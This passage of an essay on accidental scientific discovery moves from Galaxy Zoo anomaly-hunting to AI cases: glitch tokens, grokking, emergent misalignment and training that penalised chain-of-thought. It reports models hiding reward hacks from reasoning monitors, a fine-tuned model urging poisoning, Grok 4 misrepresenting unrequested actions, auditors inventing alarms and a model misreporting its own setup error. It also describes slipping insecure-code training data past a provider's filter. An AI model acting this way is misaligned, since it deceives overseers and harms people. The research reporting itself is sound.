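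The score had two parts. The "image score" measured how much the copy's pixels differed from the original's. The "feature score" compared more abstract features that the network had learned to use to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. The image score had 80 percent of the weight.

Mantha and colleagues took the 15,000 pictures with the highest overall scores and mixed them with about 185,000 chosen at random from the rest. Over two months, about 2,000 volunteers on Zooniverse looked at the pictures, 16 at a time. The volunteers followed one open instruction: "Click on any galaxies which are particularly interesting to you." They did not sort the pictures into categories. At least ten people saw each picture.

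The overall anomaly score had no appreciable correlation with the share of viewers who chose a picture. The feature score was more useful, because pictures that more than half of the viewers chose tended to score high on it, but a higher score did not reliably mean more votes.

Volunteers were much better than the software at ignoring image flaws. Experts examined random samples from one group of pictures with high anomaly scores and few volunteer votes, and found that more than 95 percent were colored streaks, patches of noise and other flaws. These flaws are rare, so the software correctly scored them as anomalies, but they don't interest astronomers. The volunteers mostly passed over them without being told to.

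The volunteers agreed least about some of the most valuable pictures. They discussed about 3,000 pictures on the project's forum and labeled many of them. Pictures they labeled as mergers or rings usually had a high share of votes, while those they labeled as gravitational lenses had a lower share but more comments. A gravitational lens is a massive object whose gravity bends the light of something behind it, often into a faint arc. A merger looks dramatic to anybody, but a small arc means little to someone who has never heard of lensing. Mantha and colleagues conclude that a project should not discard pictures with few votes, since one person who knows what a lens looks like may be enough.

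This is the varied crowd from the formula, and it shows why majority voting is the wrong way to find rare things. Voting removes individual errors, which is what Galaxy Zoo wanted for its catalog, but it also removes a correct answer that only one person gave. The same problem arises when one scientist, like Robin Warren, sees something his colleagues do not.

Giving more weight to experienced volunteers helped. Mantha and colleagues counted twice the votes of 305 volunteers who had already classified at least 100 galaxies on the main Galaxy Zoo project. These volunteers made about 40 percent of the classifications. If ten people see a faint arc and only the two experienced ones choose it, the weighting raises its share of the vote from 2/10, or 20 percent, to 4/12, or 33 percent. With this change, pictures of lenses and other rare objects moved up the ranking, while those with more common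 features moved down.

That is some of the best evidence that preparation helps volunteers find rare objects, and these volunteers gained theirs by sorting ordinary galaxies. But people who classify hundreds of galaxies may have known more astronomy to begin with. Experts also had not yet checked most of the labels, so some "lenses" may have received few votes because they weren't lenses. And no second group was given a narrower instruction, so it is unclear how much the open question contributed.

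Mantha and colleagues then tested whether software could learn from the votes and preselect pictures. One fairly strict filter, meant to keep pictures that more than half of viewers would choose, removed about 80 percent of all pictures. They report that over 80 percent of the pictures it kept were majority choices, but that it found only about 20 percent of all majority choices. These figures can't both be right. The filter kept about 20 percent of all pictures, so the majority choices it kept would be about 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of all pictures. If those were only a fifth of all majority choices, most viewers must have found about 80 percent of all pictures particularly interesting.

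The two figures were most likely swapped. If so, the majority's choices make up about 5 percent of all pictures, which is reasonable, and the filter keeps four-fifths of those choices. So it probably works better than reported at finding what most people like. It is still poor at finding lenses or the possible white dwarfs that a single volunteer labeled, because it learned from majority votes. Some of those lay far from the majority's choices in the network's map of the pictures. A looser filter, which looks for pictures that at least a tenth of viewers would choose, is safer but removes only half of the pictures.

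Even a filter that removes 80 percent of images can leave too many for people to look at. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile expects to photograph about 20 billion galaxies in ten years, and such a filter would leave 4 billion (Mantha and colleagues mistakenly say 400 million). At the pace of their 2,000 volunteers, 4 billion pictures would take more than 3,000 years. Galaxy Zoo's advantage of numbers in 2007 therefore depended on a dataset small enough for volunteers to view in full.

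The workshop report *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (2026) reaches a similar view. It describes human attention as scarce, warns that data may soon grow faster than participation, and recommends systems that send each task to whichever person or machine suits it best. That is sensible for known tasks, but for unknown ones it would be worth showing people a random sample of what the software rejects. If they looked at 1 percent of the rejected pictures, they would probably miss an object that occurs once but very likely find a kind of object that occurs 1,000 times.

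### Volunteers, academic teams and companies

The table below compares the conditions for serendipity in three settings. "Measured" means a count, survey or experiment supports the entry, "cases" means documented examples support it, and "inferred" means it is a reasonable guess. Most of the evidence on volunteers comes from astronomy, and the column on commercial pipelines is almost entirely guesswork. For instance, the research on slack in companies covered whole departments, not the teams that process data or test products.

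| | Volunteers | Academic teams | Commercial pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | Mixed, with some very experienced people (measured) | High in their own field (cases) | High for known faults, less certain for new ones (inferred) |
| **Freedom from the task** | Low in set classifications, high on forums and with open questions (cases, with some experimental support) | Moderate, depending on the grant and supervisor (cases) | Low, because the steps are fixed (inferred) |
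| **Slack** | High, but only in their own spare time (cases) | Varies, and secure funding seems to help (measured, not randomized) | Low where speed is the target (inferred) |
| **Numbers** | High, about 40 viewers per galaxy (measured) | Low, often one person per image (cases) | Software can check everything, but every copy has the same blind spots (inferred) |
| **Diversity** | Broad in occupation (inferred), narrow in education (measured) | Narrow within a group, wider in collaborations (cases) | Narrow, unless the company asks outsiders (inferred) |
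| **Instruments** | Mostly public data and their own computers (cases) | High, including large telescopes (cases) | High for the company's own products (inferred) |
| **Follow-up** | Good with existing data, poor when new observations are needed (cases) | Good once somebody is interested (cases) | Good for faults that affect the product, poor for other oddities (inferred) |
| **Route to experts** | Open but slow, about four months for the Voorwerp (cases) | Short, often a call to a colleague (cases) | Short inside the company, restricted outside it (inferred) |

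An observer's freedom to notice other things depends more on the job than on whether it is paid. A volunteer on Galaxy Zoo's sorting page had the same few buttons an employee would have, and in the experiments by Ogunseye and colleagues, people with rules said less about the background even though they weren't employees. Van Arkel could click back without falling behind on a quota, and she had a forum where vague questions were welcome, but a company could give its staff both of these.

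## Unexpected AI behavior that was found by accident

There is very little evidence on how companies notice things they weren't looking for. Some comes from AI research, where people inside and outside companies have described how they came across AI model behavior they had not predicted. Five of these cases are well known. Some were much more accidental than others, and in the last one the accident was a training mistake whose effect researchers already feared.

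### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads and writes text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. Tokens with related meanings tend to be close together.

In the winter of 2022–23, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were trainees at SERI-MATS, a program for people entering AI safety research. They were looking for a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how they sorted token embeddings into clusters and, to see what a cluster had in common, looked up the token closest to its center. They expected a typical member of the cluster but kept getting the same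 few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no apparent connection with the cluster and rarely even belonged to it.

At first they tentatively blamed the oddness of 768-dimensional space, and they could easily have stopped there. They then guessed, wrongly, that the strings were the tokens closest to the map's zero point. Next they guessed, correctly, that many of the strings were among the tokens closest to the average position of the whole vocabulary.

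Only someone who knew how embeddings normally behave would have found this strange, but the next results would have seemed strange to anybody. A web search turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins tried them on ChatGPT, which repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They then worded a request to repeat a string in twelve different ways and gave these prompts to a version of GPT-3. It often replied that it couldn't hear them or produced an unrelated word, and it answered "You're a jerk" when they asked it to repeat "StreamerBot".

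To find out how common such tokens were, they asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257. They gave the few thousand it failed to repeat correctly to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374. Of these, 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The remaining 133 or so were "truly weird". They made up less than 0.3 percent of the vocabulary, so someone who tested 100 tokens at random would have had about a 23 percent chance of finding one.

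Rumbelow and Watkins also proposed a partial explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web, but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Many of the strange tokens, which researchers now call glitch tokens, seem to come from shopping websites, game logs and Reddit threads. These strings were apparently common enough in the scraped text to become tokens, but rarely appeared in the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had no good argument for why such tokens should lie near the center of the map. Perhaps embeddings start out there and training barely moved these.

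By February 14, 2023, OpenAI seemed to have fixed the fault in ChatGPT, though an older model it still offered still had it. The same fault can arise in any model whose developer builds the vocabulary from one collection of text and trains on another. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents a method for detecting undertrained tokens automatically, so developers can now search for this fault on purpose, as Jocelyn Bell could search her old charts for scruff once she knew what it looked like.

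### Learning long after memorizing

The discovery of grokking also depended on someone looking where others would not have bothered to. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), four of them at OpenAI and one at Google, trained neural networks on small datasets they generated from simple rules. If the rule is addition on a clock with 97 hours, for example, then 96 + 3 = 2, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible sums. The network trains on some of them, and the researchers test it on the rest.

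A network can get all of its training sums right by memorizing them, yet score only about 1 percent on sums it hasn't seen, which is no better than guessing. Researchers call this overfitting and normally take it as a sign that more training won't help. Power and colleagues found that when they kept training well past that point, the network's accuracy on unseen sums sometimes rose from chance to perfect. This took more training when the dataset was smaller.

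According to a popular story, Power and colleagues discovered grokking only because somebody left a training run on by mistake. The story is plausible, because many researchers stop training once the score on unseen data stops improving, and anyone who does this would never see grokking. Barry Marshall's laboratory likewise threw away its culture plates after 48 hours, until some were left longer over a holiday. But the abstract of the paper by Power and colleagues doesn't mention an accident, and it presents the small datasets as a deliberate way to study how networks generalize. This omission doesn't refute the story, since most of the papers in Campanario's study left out the accidents involved. The story is best treated as an unconfirmed anecdote.

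Other researchers soon proposed an explanation for grokking based on the overall size of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022, *Omnigrok*). They plotted the network's error against this size and found an L-shaped curve for the training data, with low error at any size above some minimum. The curve for unseen data is U-shaped, with low error only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data almost at once and still fail on unseen data.

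What moves it into the middle range is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. In a simplified version, if the weights start at size w₀ and shrink by a small fraction γ per step, they reach a suitable size w* after about

t = ln(w₀ / w*) / γ

steps. If the weights start ten times too large and γ is 0.001, this takes about 2,300 steps. If γ is 0.0001, it takes about 23,000, and a researcher who stopped at 10,000 would conclude that the network had only memorized.

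Liu and colleagues used their explanation to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in the original kind of task. Being able to switch an effect on and off is much stronger evidence for an explanation than its fit with the first observation. Still, weight size is probably not the whole explanation. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other methods that are not neural networks. They also induced it by adding irrelevant information to the data, and they suggest that it may occur in any method that searches for a solution by weighing error against complexity. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) cites further explanations based on compression, numerical precision and an analogy with quantum entanglement, so the question is still open.

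### From insecure code to poisoned muffins

The best-documented accident is the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. It began at Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit that was studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how the nonprofit's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and other models, which means they trained the finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples showed risky choices, such as preferring a 50 percent chance of $100 to a certain $50. They did not contain words like "risk", but a model trained on them described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

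Jan Betley, one of the researchers, gives the rest of the account in *finding emergent misalignment*. The team submitted a paper on this work to a conference with a deadline of October 1, 2024. They could have published it soon afterwards but decided to strengthen it with more experiments. One of these was meant to test whether a model trained to write insecure code, which hackers can exploit, would know that it was doing so. An earlier attempt had failed because OpenAI's automatic check rejected the training file. Betley removed examples that looked suspicious, such as those with a variable named "evil_payload". He then had GPT-4o score how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman, and searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while still passing the check.

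After training on the final file of 6,000 examples, the model wrote insecure code, as intended, and rated its code's security at 15 out of 100. Betley also asked it how aligned it was with human values, though the experiment was only about code, and he says he doesn't know why he asked. The model rated its alignment at 40 out of 100, and its ratings on such questions were much lower than the original model's.

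When a chatbot gave its own values a low score, Betley's team had a reason to take the score seriously, because they had just found in their previous experiment that such self-descriptions could be accurate. Most people, lacking this preparation, would have ignored it.

Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, an academic computer scientist in Warsaw, and she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, so a safety test that only checked for compliance with harmful requests would have passed it. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and at some point got a clearly misaligned answer. In reply to other harmless questions, the model wrote that it wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it, and suggested that a woman tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze.

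In follow-up experiments, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on one set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The 5.9 percent figure is fairer because the questions in the first set were selected. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less often, and the small GPT-4o mini not at all unless the question asked for code. The model trained on insecure code also gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much more often than a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, so this broader misalignment is a different fault from willingness to help with such requests.

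Betley's list of things that could have gone differently is useful because people who make discoveries seldom record how they nearly missed them. With 2,000 examples the effect is very weak, so a slightly stricter check at OpenAI would probably have hidden it. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. If the original wording was no better, one attempt had a 5 percent chance of revealing the problem, and ten attempts had a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The team would have needed 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance. Betley doesn't remember the wording, but he is certain he made far fewer than 100 attempts.

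He also stresses how much the extra time mattered. The team posted the earlier paper more than three months after the conference deadline, and Betley spent the first of those months on other things because the insecure code experiment was a low priority. A manager who wanted the paper out in October would have had no reason to allow the delay.

Someone else might still have found emergent misalignment. Betley points out that another member of the team might have asked similar questions, and plenty of other people fine-tune models. His list suggests that the discovery could easily have failed to happen the way it did, but it doesn't show how many other ways there were to make it. It is also hard to say how surprising the result was. Betley writes that most people agree it is very surprising, but people who already know a result are poor judges of whether they would have predicted it, so only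 forecasts collected beforehand could settle the question.

Other researchers soon followed up. A team at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40 percent of the time. OpenAI researchers proposed that a model learns many "personas" from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice strengthens an immoral one. They also found that more fine-tuning can reverse the effect.

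Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report evidence that fits this idea. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from it how the model's answers would score after the fine-tuning. So which questions go wrong apparently depends partly on something already in the model. None of the different training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while leaving the model clearly better aligned. The original researchers, quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, called a comprehensive explanation "an open challenge for future work", and none of these results quite provides one.

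### What two Claudes talk about

The people who discovered emergent misalignment worked outside the company that had made the model. Anthropic's own staff discovered the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a state that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 kept ending up in, but people outside the company had seen something like it first. Anthropic described the state in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the new model's testing.

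In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Asterisk magazine, Anthropic employees Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish explain how they noticed a pattern in conversations between copies of Claude. Fish had set up many open-ended conversations with as little steering as possible, and software to sort them by topic and mood. He found that nearly all of them followed the same course. The copies quickly turned to consciousness and philosophy, then expressed more and more effusive gratitude, and ended in something like a mystical state. If the conversations went on long enough, the copies sometimes exchanged many empty messages and then a single candle emoji.

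Sam Bowman came across the same thing while trying to get surprising behavior out of models. He had seen a collection of online conversations, called the "infinite backrooms", in which copies of Claude produced dark prophecies in the style of a computer terminal. He wrote similar prompts and got almost no prophecies, but the blissful conversations turned up everywhere. His discovery was less accidental than Betley's because he was looking for surprises, though this was not the one he was after.

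Both men had also seen blissful transcripts online, and had assumed that the people who posted them used unusual prompts to steer the model there. That was reasonable, because people post strange conversations and not dull ones. Fish's experiment measured how often this happened across all its conversations, and showed that the model did it by default.

The favored explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. If fine-tuning gives a model a slight preference for warm, open-hearted conversation, two copies will reinforce it in each other. If each reply were 10 percent warmer than the last, the tone would be about 117 times as warm after 50 replies (1.1⁵⁰). Bowman thinks this explanation is about right, but one of the interviewers, Clara Collier, objected that such a feedback loop should make the conversations more and more manic, whereas they eventually go quiet. Fish agrees that they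 pass through distinct phases and adds that he would not have guessed that this one tendency would dominate so consistently. Anthropic could not trace the cause by comparing its models because they differ in too many ways at once.

Later models may not settle the question. *Section 5*, an outsider's summary of Anthropic's welfare assessment of the newer Claude Mythos Preview, appears to list a reduction in spiritual behavior, but that could have many causes. Bowman also says that published descriptions of how Claude behaves can influence later models that train on them. Unlike a pulsar, an AI model can be affected by what people write about it, so once they have described an odd habit, its reappearance in the next model is no longer independent evidence.

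### Penalties on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it to catch models that cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually software, rewards good results. Sometimes the model reward hacks, which means it finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. If the grader also sees the reasoning and penalizes shortcuts mentioned there, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer.

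*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google applied such a penalty by mistake. Google analyzed a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. These figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

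Of every 1,000 hacks at the start of the run, 112 were silent and 888 were open. If hacking rose by 26 percent, the same amount of work produced 1,260 hacks at the end.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| Openly mentioned hacks | 888 | 801 | −10% |

On this reading, the number of openly mentioned hacks fell only slightly, even though hacking-related words fell by 61 percent. The model must have used fewer such words for each hack it mentioned, or fewer of them elsewhere. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had become much rarer. (The 26 percent refers to typical features of hacks, so the totals are approximate.)

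In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, but the comparison covers only two runs.

The penalty was accidental, but its effect was not very surprising, because AI researchers already expected models to hide their reasoning if training put enough pressure on it. The case is therefore a weak example of serendipity. It is a better example of a company getting something useful out of a mistake, since the run already existed and Google only had to analyze it.

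OpenAI made the same mistake as Google. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it reports that it had let graders see the reasoning of several models it later released. It discovered this only after building software to detect the error and running it on past training. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out subtler effects.

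The AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed, but its review of OpenAI's post also describes how such tests could miss a small effect. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of its attempts, and a grader sees the reasoning in 1.5 percent of attempts and penalizes any mention it finds. The penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million (the review says 150, apparently a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its general score for openness stayed the same. The reviewer thinks it unlikely, perhaps a 3 percent chance, that anything concerning disappeared this way. If it did, the training removed the kind of rare, odd remark that an attentive reader might have noticed.

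Anthropic's version of the mistake lasted longer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward, and that the same error had already affected two earlier models. Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough to catch it. At a rate of 8 percent, the chance of drawing at least one faulty sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. For another error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would have been 1 percent at most. But Redwood adds that, to notice the error, the person checking would have needed to know that graders were not supposed to see the reasoning.

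### Who the finders were

None of the five discoveries clearly began with an unpaid volunteer.

| | Finders | What they were doing | What seemed odd | Room to follow it up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Glitch tokens** | Two trainees | Looking for prompts that produce a chosen word | The same unrelated strings at the center of many clusters | Time in a training program with no product to ship | Mostly the finders' own |
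| **Grokking** | Company researchers | Studying how networks generalize | Perfect scores long after memorization | Very long training runs, by design or by accident | Several rival accounts, many from universities |
| **Emergent misalignment** | Nonprofit staff and an academic | Testing whether models can describe their own habits | A low self-rating, which earlier work gave them reason to trust | Three extra months on a finished paper | Partial, from OpenAI and others |
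| **Spiritual conversations** | Company staff, after outsiders had posted similar ones | Open-ended tests of a new model | The same course in nearly every conversation, without steering | Exploring was part of the job | A feedback loop, unconfirmed |
| **Accidental penalty** | Company staff | Training a small model | Less talk of hacking but more hacking | Records of an existing run | Google's, with a comparison run |

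These cases suggest that people outside a company can find things in its models that its own staff have not reported, but they don't directly support the stronger claim that volunteers find what laboratories miss. OpenAI had used its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for about four years before two trainees documented the strange ones, and Truthful AI found emergent misalignment in a model that OpenAI had built and tested. Neither group had the large number of observers that helped with Hanny's Voorwerp. They succeeded because they asked questions that the company had little reason to ask, and they had the time to pursue odd answers.

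They also had skills and access that most users lack. Betley needed to be able to fine-tune GPT-4o, and Rumbelow and Watkins needed a model's embeddings, which were available because OpenAI had released GPT-2 publicly. Someone who only chatted with a model could have stumbled on one glitch token but would have had no practical way to find the other hundred or so.

Five famous successes cannot show whether company staff or unpaid users are better at noticing the unexpected. One reason is survivorship bias, since published cases undercount what both groups find. A company may fix a strange fault without telling anyone, and a user may post a strange conversation that no researcher reads. We also do not know how many hours either group spent with the models.

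The blissful conversations are the closest thing to a discovery by users, though it is unclear whether the people who posted them were working unpaid. They noticed the behavior before Bowman and Fish did, and their reports reached the right people. But Bowman and Fish underestimated the reports, because it wasn't clear what the transcripts were or how much prompting had gone into them. A full record of the prompts and a count of the conversations that ended differently might have persuaded Anthropic to look sooner.

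## How to search for AI behavior that nobody has predicted

Developers mostly test AI models for problems that somebody has already described. They also have tools that explore a model's behavior more freely and tools that sort through real conversations. All of these methods can miss an unexpected behavior, either because it never occurs during the test or because nobody notices it.

### Tests for named risks

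A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes Claude training other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of failure, including violations of privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that did not make the models less capable. So once a failure has a benchmark, software can do much of the work of reducing it. But somebody has to identify the failure before anyone can build a benchmark for it, and nobody had identified emergent misalignment until Betley's team came across it.

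Benchmarks also go out of date. Anthropic points out that test questions can leak into later models' training data, and that models can become too capable for a test to measure what its designers intended.

Fixed tests do help developers notice one kind of surprise, a large difference in score between two successive models. The earlier model's score is a baseline, which developers wouldn't have if the test changed every time.

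### What auditing agents explore

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests models through conversations instead of fixed questions. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario. One model, the auditor, plays the user, simulates any tools and adapts to what the model being tested, the target, does. Another model, the judge, summarizes the transcript and scores it on set dimensions, such as whether the target deceived the user. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model with only minutes of hands-on work.

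The auditor can take a conversation somewhere the seed's writer did not foresee, but every conversation starts from a situation that somebody imagined. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, partly to make unexpected behavior more likely to surface. The new seeds cover situations such as collusion between AI agents. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditors and had three judges score each transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model.

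If no scoring dimension covers an odd habit, the habit doesn't change the scores, though the judge may still mention it in the summary. People therefore learn more if they also read the transcripts. For example, xAI's model Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found a more specific pattern: Grok 4 did things nobody had asked for, then misrepresented them when questioned.

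Many models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. To make the tests more realistic, the Petri team rewrote seeds and added software that prompts the auditor to redo implausible messages. The rate at which Claude models said they were being tested then fell by a median of 47 percent. However, several of the tested models also took fewer actions that nobody had requested. After reading those transcripts, the team concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later, among mundane details, and some models missed or ignored them. A lower score can therefore mean that the model didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave.

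In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic had used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. Such tests should reveal behavior that depends on those details and that an invented setting might never trigger.

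Petri 3.0 also incorporates Bloom, which has a narrower purpose. A researcher specifies one behavior, and Bloom generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behavior occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, published results for four behaviors in 16 models. Bloom is of little use for finding a behavior that nobody has named, but someone who sees a strange behavior in one transcript could use it to find out whether the behavior is common. Kyle Fish did something similar when he counted blissful conversations after seeing a few online.

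Developers can train auditors to investigate better, but must be careful about what they reward. Rosu and Wang (2026, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its transcripts were, or for correctly identifying a behavior they had planted in the target. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and many of the targets had nothing wrong with them. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms about normal targets.

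A company that pays a bounty for each alarming report may get the same result as Rosu and Wang's first attempts. Their success is also weak evidence of how well the auditor would find behavior nobody had imagined, because somebody had to invent every planted behavior.

### Sorting conversations without categories

Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, starts from real conversations. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups. Nobody has to decide the groups in advance. Clio once revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules, so checking conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

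This approach provides a lot of exposure, because millions of users put a model in situations that no tester would think of. It is weaker at noticing unexpected behavior, because somebody still chooses what the summaries describe, even though nobody chooses the groups. Rosu and Wang used Clio's method on 81,000 transcripts to see what their auditors had learned. Each summary described the auditor's strategy, and the summaries fell into 14 broad types. If an auditor had used an ordinary strategy but written every third sentence in Latin, its summary would probably not have mentioned the Latin.

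Rare behavior is also hard to find this way. With 81,000 transcripts and 14 types, the average type contains about 5,800 transcripts, so a behavior that appears in only eight transcripts will not get its own type. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few users. It is therefore best at finding unexpected but common behavior, such as the blissful conversations.

An analyst could instead look at the conversations that fit no group well. As with the galaxy pictures that Mantha and colleagues' software picked out, many would probably just be flawed, with garbled text, empty messages or broken files. Someone would have to remove those before the rest were worth reading.

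### Can AI models be the prepared observers?

AI models now produce far more text than people can read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. METR used AI models instead, at a cost of about $400,000, but had doubts about their reliability.

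A model trained on much of the internet should be well prepared in one sense, because it has learned a great deal about what is normal. Researchers have tested whether models use that knowledge to detect anomalies.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Yanai and Lercher's gorilla dataset. Both models got the open question, without the hypotheses that had distracted students. Both calculated averages and made a scatter plot, but neither mentioned anything odd about the plot.

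The models had apparently written code to draw the plot without examining the picture, so like the students who never plotted the data, they hadn't seen the pattern. They did better when the tester uploaded an image of the plot. GPT-4o said that the points had formed "an artistic pattern" and offered to redraw them differently, which might have hidden the pattern. Claude correctly concluded that someone had generated or heavily processed the data, which was more useful to a health researcher than recognizing the gorilla would have been. The test covers one conversation with each model, and neither model got the version with hypotheses, so it can't show whether a narrow task distracts models as it does people.

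Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, tested whether models notice a plot that contradicts what they know. One example used a well-known dataset in which cars with more horsepower travel fewer miles per gallon. Posit, the software company that published a version of the article, shows the line of code that secretly altered it:

new horsepower = highest horsepower − horsepower

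This turns a strong negative correlation into an equally strong positive one, so the most powerful cars now seem to be the most efficient. Couch and Altman made 11 such examples, and the title of their paper gives the result. Bruner and Postman's students made a similar mistake when they called a red spade black, but they saw the card for only a fraction of a second. A model can examine a plot for as long as its developer allows.

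Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so newer tests are a better guide. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

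The unanswered runs were a real anomaly, and GPT-6 Astra noticed them. Its mistake was not checking whether the method was at fault, which Dunbar's biologists usually checked first. A person who saw that more than a fifth of the answers were empty would probably have looked at the settings.

Newer models still had related problems a month later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In a search for unexpected behavior, these weaknesses would make models worse at judging which observations matter and following them up, and reading faster won't fix that.

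Models also have trouble inventing new methods when nobody tells them what to look for. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best agents achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

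The task here is to read ordinary transcripts and point out anything strange. None of these tests gave a 2026 model that task, but they do suggest how to use models for it. A model can read every transcript and propose oddities, but someone should ask it to rule out errors in the setup before it reports an oddity. A person should also read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Using models from several companies would help, because copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

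### Changes that developers could make

The order of instructions may matter. A developer could ask people to read a transcript and write down anything that seems interesting or strange before giving them the checklist of known risks. Yanai and Lercher's experiment suggests that an open question works less well when it comes after specific ones. People would have to go through each transcript twice, and there would be more reports to check. The evidence comes from studies that used datasets and imaginary insects, so developers should try this on a small scale first.

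Examples may be better than rules for training new readers. In the Tyran experiment, learning from examples led people to report more irrelevant changes than learning from rules did, with almost no loss on the defining features. A new reader of transcripts could likewise start by reading 20 ordinary conversations. This takes more time than handing over a checklist, and different readers will probably apply labels less consistently. Rules are still better for counting a known problem.

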